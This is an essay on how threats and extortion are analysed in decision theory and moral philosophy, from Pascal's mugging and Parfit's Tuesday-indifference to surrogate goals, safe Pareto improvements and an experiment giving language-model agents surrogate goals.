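Someone who only has to describe a penalty can make it larger with very little effort. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

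The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. The fourth arrow repeats the process and gives an incomparably larger number.

Let *N* be the number of victims, and suppose that the target considers each death as bad as losing *v* dollars. For the small sum demanded, he does better to pay when

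*q* × *N* × *v* > 5

If *N* is 10 and *v* is a million, his critical risk is one in two million. As *N* grows, the critical risk falls towards zero. Yudkowsky says that with 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, the product would still be enormous even if *q* were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1.

The target might reply that *q* is smaller still. Yudkowsky's argument against this uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. It gives each hypothesis an initial probability that halves with every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program for it. A program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3 with short instructions for calculating it, without writing the number out in full. Adding another arrow therefore lowers the probability slightly but vastly increases the number of victims, so the expected harm keeps growing.

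Paying must also make the victims safer. If they were just as likely to die after the target paid, he would have no reason to pay. One early commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that the two possibilities would cancel out, and another replied that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. If *r* is the chance that the stranger kills his victims anyway, the condition becomes

(*q* − *r*) × *N* × *v* > 5

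With so many victims, even a tiny difference between *q* and *r* is decisive. Yudkowsky contrasts this case with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God because heaven would be infinitely good. Critics can answer the wager by imagining other gods who reward unbelief, since one infinite reward can cancel another. The stakes in the threat are finite, so they would cancel only if their probabilities balanced exactly.

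Yudkowsky thought a person would laugh at the stranger, but worried that an AI built to follow these calculations would pay. He would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than hand over five dollars, but admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

Not everyone is vulnerable. A target who didn't care about simulated people could keep his money without needing a theory of small probabilities.

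In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger tries to threaten Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he makes an offer instead. He claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger has them and would keep any promise he made that night. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the ten livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one. He values every extra day equally, so he hands over the wallet.

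The calculation works the same way for a threat. If the mugger had threatened to take away 1,000 quadrillion happy days, Pascal's critical risk would have been one in 1,000 quadrillion, and he would have thought the threat a hundred times more likely than that. But as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, a general policy of ignoring blackmail would deal with the threat but not the offer. The offer therefore shows that the problem is partly in the calculation.

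### A limit on how bad things can be

If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for the target, a mugger can't lower the critical risk indefinitely. Suppose that the badness of *N* deaths for some target is

1 billion × *N* / (*N* + 1 billion)

One death then counts for almost exactly 1, a billion deaths count for 500 million, and no number of deaths counts for as much as 1 billion. If losing five dollars is a thousandth as bad as one death, the target's critical risk never falls below one in a trillion, so he would keep his money if he trusted the mugger no more than Pascal did.

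The limit that protects the target also makes a trillion deaths count as less than twice as bad as a billion under this formula. The target would therefore rather face a 50% risk of a trillion deaths than the certainty of a billion, even though the risk would kill 500 times as many people on average. Raising the limit makes such choices less common but leaves the target more vulnerable to the mugger. If the limit were a million times higher and the formula otherwise kept its shape, the critical risk could fall to one in 1,000 quadrillion, and Pascal's level of trust would be enough to make the target pay.

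Bounded utility is useful to an agent even if nobody ever threatens it. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, for agents of a certain kind, no action has a defined expected utility if their utility has no bound and they give every computable hypothesis some chance. But whether a target's utility has a bound depends on what the target prefers. Someone who really thinks that twice as many deaths are always twice as bad can't adopt a bound without changing his values.

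### Believing larger threats less

Another response is to lower *q* as the claimed stakes grow, without changing the target's preferences. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first, giving the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing him 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing 20,000. The philosopher Peter Baumann develops this point in *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply to Bostrom, and notes that the mugger never objects to it. On this view, Pascal goes wrong later, when he names a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, however large.

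To keep the expected harm from growing with *N*, *q* must fall at least as fast as *N* rises. If a threat to a hundred times as many people is only ten times less believable, the expected harm is ten times greater. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why *q* should fall fast enough, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. If one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* can be in that position. The target should therefore divide the probability that he is in it by *N*. The *N*s then cancel, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

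Yudkowsky (2013) objects in *Pascal's Muggle* that a target who starts with such low probabilities could never change his mind. Suppose the stranger offers to save a number of people written as 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, and the target gives this a chance of 1 in that number. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant figure appears in the sky. Even if this is a trillion trillion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, it removes only 24 of the 10^100 zeros from the odds against the offer, so the target must still treat it as bogus.

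Hanson's argument also has the odd consequence that bystanders could apparently believe the stranger while the target must not, because bystanders don't control anyone's fate. The argument depends on the victims being people, who might have found themselves in the target's place. A paperclip maximiser threatened with the destruction of 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips couldn't use the argument, because paperclips don't make decisions and so couldn't have been in its place.

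Some people would ignore probabilities below a certain size. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled cut-off and concedes that some arbitrariness remains. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Jeffrey Russell's (2022) continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. This is sensible advice when the mugger claims magic powers, but the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* doesn't rely on magic. He wants a free pint, and argues from plausible facts about how many people may live in the future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect them, so doubting outlandish stories is less help against him.

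For threats of ordinary size, the target can usually check whether similar threateners have kept their word. The proposals differ mainly in how they treat threats with stakes so large that no such record exists.

### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of a strange preference is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, though he knows that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar, that the pain will be as bad as on any other day, and that he will be the one who suffers it. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anybody would.

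Suppose a man does not care about pain he will feel on a Tuesday. On Monday, a robber threatens to torture him unless he hands over his purse. Losing the purse would cost him 1, and torture on any other day would cost him 100. If the robber threatens to torture him on Wednesday, the critical risk is 1%, meaning that he will hand over the purse only if he thinks the chance of torture is higher than that. If the robber threatens to do it on Tuesday, the torture would cost him nothing, and he will refuse even if he is certain it will happen. If the torture left an injury that still hurt on Wednesday, and this cost him 10, the critical risk for the Tuesday threat would be 10%.

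Parfit describes other gaps in concern that could protect people from threats. One man cares equally about every part of the next year, and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time. A threatener who postponed a penalty from the eleventh month to the thirteenth would double the man's critical risk. Another man cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home and very little about anyone farther away, so a threat to harm a hostage who lives farther away would put little pressure on him.

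These patterns of concern seem bizarre, but Parfit considers them cruder versions of common ones. Many people care less about pain the further in the future it is, and care more about their neighbours than about distant strangers.

### Has he ignored a reason?

Parfit thinks the man has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday and is irrational to ignore it. He was arguing against followers of David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On Hume's view, reasoning is about what is true, and a desire can't be false. Parfit answers that people have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. He thinks the man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will fall on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

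Correcting the man's beliefs wouldn't help, since he has no false ones. He is therefore a difficult case for subjectivists, who hold that people's reasons depend on what they want, or would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit later built a general argument on this kind of case, which Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
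2. Subjective theories can't account for this reason when a person has no present desire to avoid the agony, even after ideal deliberation.
3. Subjective theories are therefore false.

Bernard Williams would have questioned the first premise. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives he already has. Williams understood motives broadly, including patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects (quoted in Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*). The Tuesday man might therefore have a reason to pay the robber because his wife would be distressed, or because he has to give a concert on Wednesday. But if Tuesday's pain would affect nothing he cares about, then on Williams's view the threat gives him no reason to pay, however terrible the pain.

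Sharon Street defended a similar position in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that a person's reasons follow from the values he happens to start with. As Walden explains her view, if someone can coherently and self-consciously remain indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, nobody has grounds for saying he has a reason to avoid that pain. Critics often point to an uncomfortable consequence of this view, that a perfectly coherent Caligula who enjoys torturing people has no reason to stop if none of his values counts against it.

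Street's defence depends on imagining the Tuesday man in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes the two versions of him that Street considers. In the first, his concerns change at midnight. On Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries frantically to undo the arrangement. In the second, he never minds Tuesday pain, even while he is feeling it. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that a strange evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays he can feel pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and he seems odd but not obviously irrational.

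Chappell objects that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, so his preference is the ordinary one for having pain when it won't bother him. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. Chappell's test is to let him choose between two experiences produced by a machine. One is intense suffering on Tuesday, with his detachment switched off, perhaps by convincing him that it is Wednesday. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays if he chooses Wednesday, and he seems as irrational as Parfit's man if he chooses Tuesday.

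This is a strong objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. Parfit held that a sensation is bad only if the person having it dislikes it, so he could agree that Indy has nothing to fear. Indy will not dislike the pain that a robber threatens to inflict on Tuesday, but Parfit's man will hate it.

Some subjectivists think they can criticise Parfit's man too. Michael Smith argued that the man's desires draw an arbitrary distinction and are less unified than other people's. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only if nothing about the objects of desire justifies it, and that subjectivists don't believe objects justify desires. Sobel avoids this dispute by proposing that if someone will have a reason to get something in the future, he has a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the torture to stop, so on Monday he already has a reason to hand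 over his purse.

Sobel's principle gives Indy no reason to pay, because he won't mind the pain on Tuesday either, so it doesn't imply that pain is bad for everyone. Parfit might deny that a theory with this principle is still subjectivist, and Sobel says that subjectivists should then give up the name and keep the theory. The principle probably needs a limit, since someone who expects to become cruel doesn't obviously have a reason to collect instruments of torture for his future self. The Tuesday man doesn't raise this problem, because his later wish is only to be free of agony. His case therefore gives subjectivists a reason to count future desires, but it doesn't force them to accept that some things are worth avoiding regardless of what anyone ever wants.

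Whether the threat gives him a reason is separate from whether it works. On Monday it doesn't work, whichever philosopher is right, because he ignores any reason it gives him to hand over the purse. Frankfurt's man with a terror of bees is the opposite case, because he gives in to a threat although he judges that he has more reason to refuse.

A measure of a threat based on the target's own preferences must specify whether it uses his preferences when he decides or when he suffers the penalty. Predicting whether he will comply requires the preferences he has when he decides. His preferences during the penalty seem more relevant to judging how badly the robber would hurt him, because he will be in agony on Tuesday regardless of what he thought on Monday.

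If a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, a robber who only wants his purse can threaten to torture him on Wednesday instead. The robber could also wait until Tuesday, start the torture and offer to stop, since the man does care about pain while he is feeling it.

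## Changing one's values, or refusing on principle, to escape threats

A target that cares about more things can be threatened in more ways. *The Aliens have Landed!*, a short story on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example. General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him to say that 2,376 aliens have landed and that humanity must surrender. The aliens are small black spheres, so flimsy that one crumbles in Thud's hand, but they are powerful computers. Years earlier, some people copied their brains into a computer and posted the data online, and the aliens are now torturing a trillion simulated copies of them. They will continue until humanity marches its ten billion citizens into death camps. Fred has checked that the aliens are telling the truth, and he thinks surrender would be better on the whole. Thud, who doesn't care about simulated people, fires him and goes back to bed.

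Suppose Fred thinks that torturing one simulated person is as bad as killing one human being. For him, the torture is then a hundred times as bad as the end of humanity, so he should surrender if doing so would raise the chance of the torture stopping by more than one percentage point. Thud would not surrender even if doing so were certain to stop the torture.

Fred later has nightmares about the simulated people and consults an analyst, who can find no inconsistency in Thud's attitude. The analyst gives Fred a procedure for changing his own preferences and leaves him to decide whether to use it. Fred has some reason to use it because, like the machine that wanted as few staples as possible, he has a preference that others can frustrate with very little effort.

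However, the story doesn't show that caring about simulations is Fred's mistake. If the aliens had kidnapped nine-tenths of humanity and ordered the rest to kill themselves, Thud would have had the same problem. Fred is in trouble because he cares about the victims and also follows a rule of giving in whenever this prevents more harm than it causes. He could drop the rule and still care about the victims.

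For a change of values to protect humanity, the aliens would also have to know about it. If they suspected that Fred was pretending, and the torture took them almost no effort, they might as well carry on. By Fred's current values, this would be terrible, because a trillion people would still be suffering and he would no longer want to help them.

### The drug that defeats a robber

In a case that Parfit calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a change of mind does help the people the target cares about. A man breaks into a house and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

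The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. "Go ahead," he says. "I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. The robber now has no way to make him open the safe. The owner also looks unlikely to write down the robber's license plate number, so the robber has less reason to kill him.

After taking the drug, the owner still loves his children and still feels the pain, but what he minds no longer guides what he does. A threat therefore works only if the target both minds the penalty and will act to avoid it.

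Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, which he calls "rational irrationality". While the drug lasts, the owner does crazy things, and Parfit thinks they remain irrational even though taking the drug was wise.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the person to have, even if the act itself does harm. He also pointed out that the owner's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by changing the story. Suppose the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does. The owner then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber already knows about the drug, so the fire convinces nobody. But it results from a disposition that is protecting the owner's family,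 so Gauthier would have to call it rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

They agree that the owner should take the drug, so what we call his behaviour afterwards may matter little in his case. It matters more for someone who can still think clearly and has to decide whether to stick to a policy that has gone wrong. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made herself into someone who always carries out her threats, which lets her force the other to work as her slave. He frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. She can see that he has changed, and that threatening him would only get them both killed. But one day she forgets, and threatens to blow up the island unless he gives her a coconut. He refuses, and they both die.

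Parfit thinks that the man was right to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to keep the coconut. Gauthier at first defended keeping it. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit replies that the man might have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition would then have been good for him on balance, so under Gauthier's revised rule he should die for a coconut even if a rescue party had just landed on the beach.

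Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. But he developed his theory to show that people should keep their promises even when they could gain by secretly breaking them. A trustworthy disposition is useful while someone is negotiating an agreement but may be a burden when the time comes to keep it.

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh compares two of Gauthier's theories. In 1984, Gauthier held that people should carry out both their threats and their promises, but by 1994 he held this only of promises. MacIntosh himself proposes that it can be rational to adopt a new aim if doing so would serve the old one. A slave who came to value defiance for its own sake would then have a reason to keep the coconut, although he might still value his life more.

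Parfit's example is persuasive partly because the woman made the last threat by mistake. She had forgotten how the man would respond, so his willingness to refuse could not have deterred her.

### When a policy of refusal pays

Someone who can't change his values, or doesn't want to, can still protect himself by refusing all threats, but only if this policy affects whether people threaten him. Suppose Alice can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of Bob's, and demands $1,000 not to. Of the people in her position, 95% find out how Bob responds to threats and threaten him only if they expect to gain. The other 5% threaten him regardless, and always destroy the $10,000 if he refuses. If Bob always pays, he loses $1,000 to each of these people. If he always refuses, he loses $10,000 to 5% of them, an average of $500 per person. Refusing is the better policy as long as more than 90% of them take it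 into account.

The same question applies to the aliens. If they would have stayed away had they expected humanity to refuse, a known policy of refusing would have prevented the threat. But the policy would have achieved nothing if they were going to torture the simulations until somebody surrendered, whatever they expected.

Refusal also works badly against threateners who gain by punishing it. A government that jails a tax protester may lose money on him, but it encourages everyone else to pay, so it would have a reason to jail him even if it knew he would never give in.

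A policy of refusal can also lose its effect because people don't keep to it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* recounts that the G8 countries agreed not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain kept to the agreement. If a kidnapper thinks a government will probably pay in the end, its official refusal gives him little reason to leave its citizens alone.

### Refusing some of the time

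Bob doesn't have to refuse every time to make threats unprofitable. Let *p* be the chance that he pays, and suppose that Alice always presses the button if he doesn't. On average she gains

1,000 × *p* − 500 × (1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/3.

| How often Bob pays | Alice's average gain from threatening him |
|---|---|
| Always | $1,000 |
| Half the time | $250 |
| One time in three | $0 |
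| Three times in ten | −$50 |
| Never | −$500 |

Threatening Bob is therefore no longer worthwhile once he complies less than a third of the time. The responder in the ultimatum game who accepted $20 only 60% of the time relied on the same kind of calculation.

Partial refusal costs less than total refusal when it fails to deter. If Bob pays three times in ten, an extortionist who ignores his policy costs him $7,300 on average, compared with $10,000 if he never pays. Partial refusal is therefore better than always paying if more than about 86% of extortionists take the policy into account, while never paying requires more than 90%.

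But Bob has to know what the threat costs Alice. If pressing the button cost her only $100, he would have to pay less than one time in eleven. If it cost her nothing, she would profit from any chance of his paying, and even a firm refusal would give her no reason not to try. The aliens' threat costs them almost nothing, since their spheres run on sunlight. The size of the demand matters too. If Alice demanded $4,500, Bob would have to pay less than one time in ten.

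If Bob could retaliate, he could refuse less often and still make threats against him unprofitable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives him a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in total. Threatening him is then unprofitable on average if he complies less than five times in seven. But if he has to retaliate, he ends up $11,000 worse off.

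Bob must also be willing to follow his own lottery. Suppose he rolls dice to decide whether to pay, and the roll requires him to refuse Alice when she is obviously serious. He would then much prefer to pay, and if she can foresee that he will roll again, his policy won't protect him.

### Deciding after the threat has been made

Decision theorists disagree about what Bob should do in that position. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, taking the past as settled. Alice has already threatened Bob, and nothing he does now can change that, so on this theory he should pay if he believes her. It can still be rational on the theory for him to commit to refusing *before* anybody threatens him, for example by signing a contract that would make paying ruinously expensive.

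Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares set out in 2017, Bob should instead choose as if he were deciding what his way of making decisions will produce wherever it is used, including in the mind of anyone who predicts him accurately. If Alice worked out how he would respond before making her threat, a disposition to refuse would have made the threat less likely, so he has a reason to refuse even if he never signed anything.

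Under updateless decision theory, Bob should follow the policy that would have looked best before he learned anything about his situation. Suppose again that 95% of extortionists take his policy into account. If he always refuses and somebody threatens him anyway, he can infer that he has met one of the other 5%. Under causal decision theory, he should now pay $1,000 to save $10,000. An updateless Bob still refuses, because always refusing costs him $500 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying.

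This case resembles that of the man who dies for a coconut. Parfit would presumably say of both men that it was wise to become someone who refuses, but that refusing is now irrational. A defender of updateless decision theory could answer that Bob can't have the benefits of the policy if he plans to abandon it whenever following it would harm him. If Bob paid only those extortionists who had plainly ignored his policy, others would take care to ignore it too.

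Alice can exploit this by committing herself before she learns anything about Bob. If she wires the button to a timer and throws away the key, he faces a threat that his refusal can no longer prevent. If Bob is an updateless agent, he may disregard even this threat, reasoning that Alice would not have set the timer if she had expected him to refuse. That protects him if Alice considered his likely response, but not if she sets such timers out of habit.

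*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and so predict each other perfectly. The target might be programmed to refuse, in which case the threatener sees that she has nothing to gain and leaves him alone. It is just as plausible that the threatener is programmed to carry out her threats, and the target sees this and complies. Their ability to predict each other doesn't determine which of these happens. If only one agent can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor will see any commitment the other makes and have to adapt to it.

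Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, study a threatener who has already committed herself and doesn't have to punish anyone. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $10,000 while her rival keeps his prices high, and would earn $6,000 if he cut them. Cutting them would cost him $500, so he doesn't. An outsider now makes a binding commitment to give the rival $600 if he cuts his prices, unless the shopkeeper pays her a fee. The shopkeeper should pay any fee below $4,000. The outsider doesn't spend the $600 if the shopkeeper pays, and she harms nobody directly even if the shopkeeper refuses. But in this model the shopkeeper has no chance to adopt a policy before the outsider commits, so we can't learn from it how well such a policy would have protected her.

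Updateless reasoning might also discourage some agents from making threats. An agent who didn't yet know whether she would be the threatener or the target might prefer that nobody made threats. If she thinks other agents reason as she does, she may refrain from extortion even after learning that she is the one able to make the threat.

If both sides rush to commit, each may get their worst result. Alice is bound to press the button and Bob is bound to refuse, so she loses $500 and he loses everything.

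### Giving threateners something else to aim at

A surrogate goal would make such an outcome less harmful. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld thought of it in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to prevent future suffering. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, and Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

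The example that Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives is a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She might face a death threat from someone who wants her money. She therefore gives herself an additional aim, which is to prevent the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The scheme is supposed to work like this:

1. She comes to mind the sphere as much as she minds dying.
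2. The threatener finds out, and threatens to make the sphere instead of killing her.
3. She responds just as she would have responded to the death threat, so she may well pay.
4. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the world contains an unusual piece of platinum and she is still alive.

She is still no less likely to lose her money. The scheme helps only when somebody carries out a threat. If Fred had hated blank screens as much as torture, the aliens could have threatened him with a trillion blank screens. Nobody would have suffered in the spheres, but Fred would still have wanted to march humanity into the camps.

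The scheme also makes two measures of a threat that usually agree give different results. The sphere is as serious a threat as death by the woman's new preferences, but no threat by the preferences she had when she designed the scheme.

Baumann doubts that people can change their values so precisely, but he suggests that anger at the burning of flags or holy books might work a little like a surrogate goal. He thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for AI systems, because developers could include them from the start.

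### What a surrogate goal has to be like

A surrogate goal should not interfere with ordinary life. Platinum spheres of one exact size rarely appear by accident, so the woman can usually forget about them. She could also arrange to mind the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers to trade.

The threatener must not be able to combine the two threats easily. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, killing her would violate both goals at once. Even with the sphere, a threatener who wanted to frighten her more could threaten both to make it and to kill her. Baumann suggests that she should mind larger spheres more, without limit, so that a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a larger one.

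The threatener also has to believe that she has changed. Once she minds the sphere, she has a reason to hide this, because telling people invites them to threaten her with it. Announcing the change before making it would be easier. If nobody believes her, threateners will go on threatening to kill her, which leaves her no worse off.

The hardest requirement is that the new goal should make threatening her neither more nor less attractive. If it makes threats more profitable, she will face more of them. If it makes them less profitable, threateners may punish her for adopting it by harming what she originally cared about. The sphere seems a poor choice by this standard because it would weigh almost 900 kg and cost a robber far more than a bullet.

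Private information makes this balance harder to achieve. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models threateners who know better than the target what carrying out each threat would cost them, for instance in reputation. Suppose that Bob pays 40% of the time when somebody demands $1,000, and that harming him costs any threatener $500. Threatening him is then worth $100 on average. Bob adopts a surrogate goal, which would cost Alice $400 to violate but would cost Carol $600. If Bob responds to both kinds of threat in the same way, Alice can expect $160 from threatening the surrogate goal, so she will switch to it. Carol can expect only $40, so she will go on threatening Bob himself.

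If Bob paid 44% of the time when somebody threatened the surrogate goal, Carol would expect $104, just enough to make her switch to threatening it. But Alice would expect $216, more than twice what she could have made before Bob had a surrogate goal. Bob could instead give in less often to threats of real harm, but that would make threateners worse off and might provoke the punishment that Baumann worries about.

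Other people complicate the choice of goal. A death threat against the woman also frightens her family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, no single sphere will pressure them all, and a threatener may go back to threatening her life. Sharing one goal would solve this, but each relative would then have to worry about threats aimed at the others.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Now that the woman really minds the sphere, she has the same reason to deflect threats about it that she once had to deflect threats to her life. She might adopt a second surrogate goal or get rid of the first. Baumann replied that she could also come to want her new values to stay as they are. He thinks an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its values, because it could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres as seriously as threats to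 its life. This seems a good answer for an agent that can follow such a policy, but it makes the surrogate goal depend on the same kind of resolve as refusing to give in to threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into what they called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved. They can therefore agree to it without first agreeing on who would have won.

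In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a deal to toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the first driver's utility and then the second's.

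| What the drivers choose | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, each driver secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both have already committed to actions and payments that depend on what they write. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0. He would never choose this on his own, because swerving is always better for him. But if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that they really crash and a 7/12 chance that they both swerve. The lottery is worth −2 to each on average.

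Every number in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling utilities like this doesn't change anyone's choices, so the drivers have no reason to write down anything other than what they would have done on the road. In both games, for example, a driver does better to dare if he thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. Yet no outcome is worse for either driver than in the original game, and the outcome when both dare is much better.

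The argument depends on the numbers being utilities. If they were dollars, a risk-averse driver might well become bolder when a crash cost him less. The argument also assumes that people ignore options that are always worse for them, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

A surrogate goal changes the conflict between Alice and Bob in a similar way. Suppose Bob hands his decisions to an agent that minds Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as it minds her destroying Bob's $10,000. If she threatens to burn the money, her costs and her chances of success are the same as before. If the agent pays, Bob loses $1,000, as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $500 and Bob loses nothing.

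The parties may still struggle to agree, because there are often several safe Pareto improvements and they may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. In these games, letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing one harder, because it gave the players more to bargain over.

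They also show how to find an improvement when the players can't create any extra value between themselves. In the original version of Chicken, without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total, and a crash is worth −18. The drivers could commit to avoiding the crash when both papers say "dare" and paying an outsider the 24 this saves. They would sell the right to this payment in advance and share the price. If each driver dares one time in six, both will dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers don't have to agree on how likely a crash is, but somebody has to be willing to bet on it.

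All this requires commitments that the other side can trust. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who act through computer programs and proposes a form of renegotiation in which the programs first compute what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful, such as a refusal followed by punishment, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both players. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines commitments that others can check only after the game. These may be easier to arrange than showing an opponent one's source code, but a player still needs a reason to keep a promise, since the check comes too late to stop him from breaking it.

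### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In one example, Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. A model acting for Bob should respond the same way if she threatens to burn the $100 instead.

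The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. They compared several methods, the simplest of which was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples, to respond to money-burning threats as it usually responded to the matching ordinary threats. A third method split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the scenario contained a money-burning threat. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it responded to the rewritten version without knowing it had been changed.

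Fine-tuning matched the responses to the two kinds of threat most closely, and the method with separate conversations was almost as good. Just asking the model worked much worse, probably in part because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user has less reason to give in. Giving in less often would defeat the purpose, because Alice would go back to threatening the advertisements.

The researchers also gave the models 1,216 situations in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, and here they wanted the models' behaviour to stay the same. The method with separate conversations changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. A real agent might also answer hostile advertisements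 with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

No threatener in the experiment had to choose which threat to make. Since the models were meant to treat both threats alike, Alice would have no reason to prefer burning money. To give her one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in when somebody threatens its user directly. But if Alice had never heard of surrogate goals, she would threaten to run the advertisements as usual, and because the agent would be less likely to give in, she would be more likely to end up running them.
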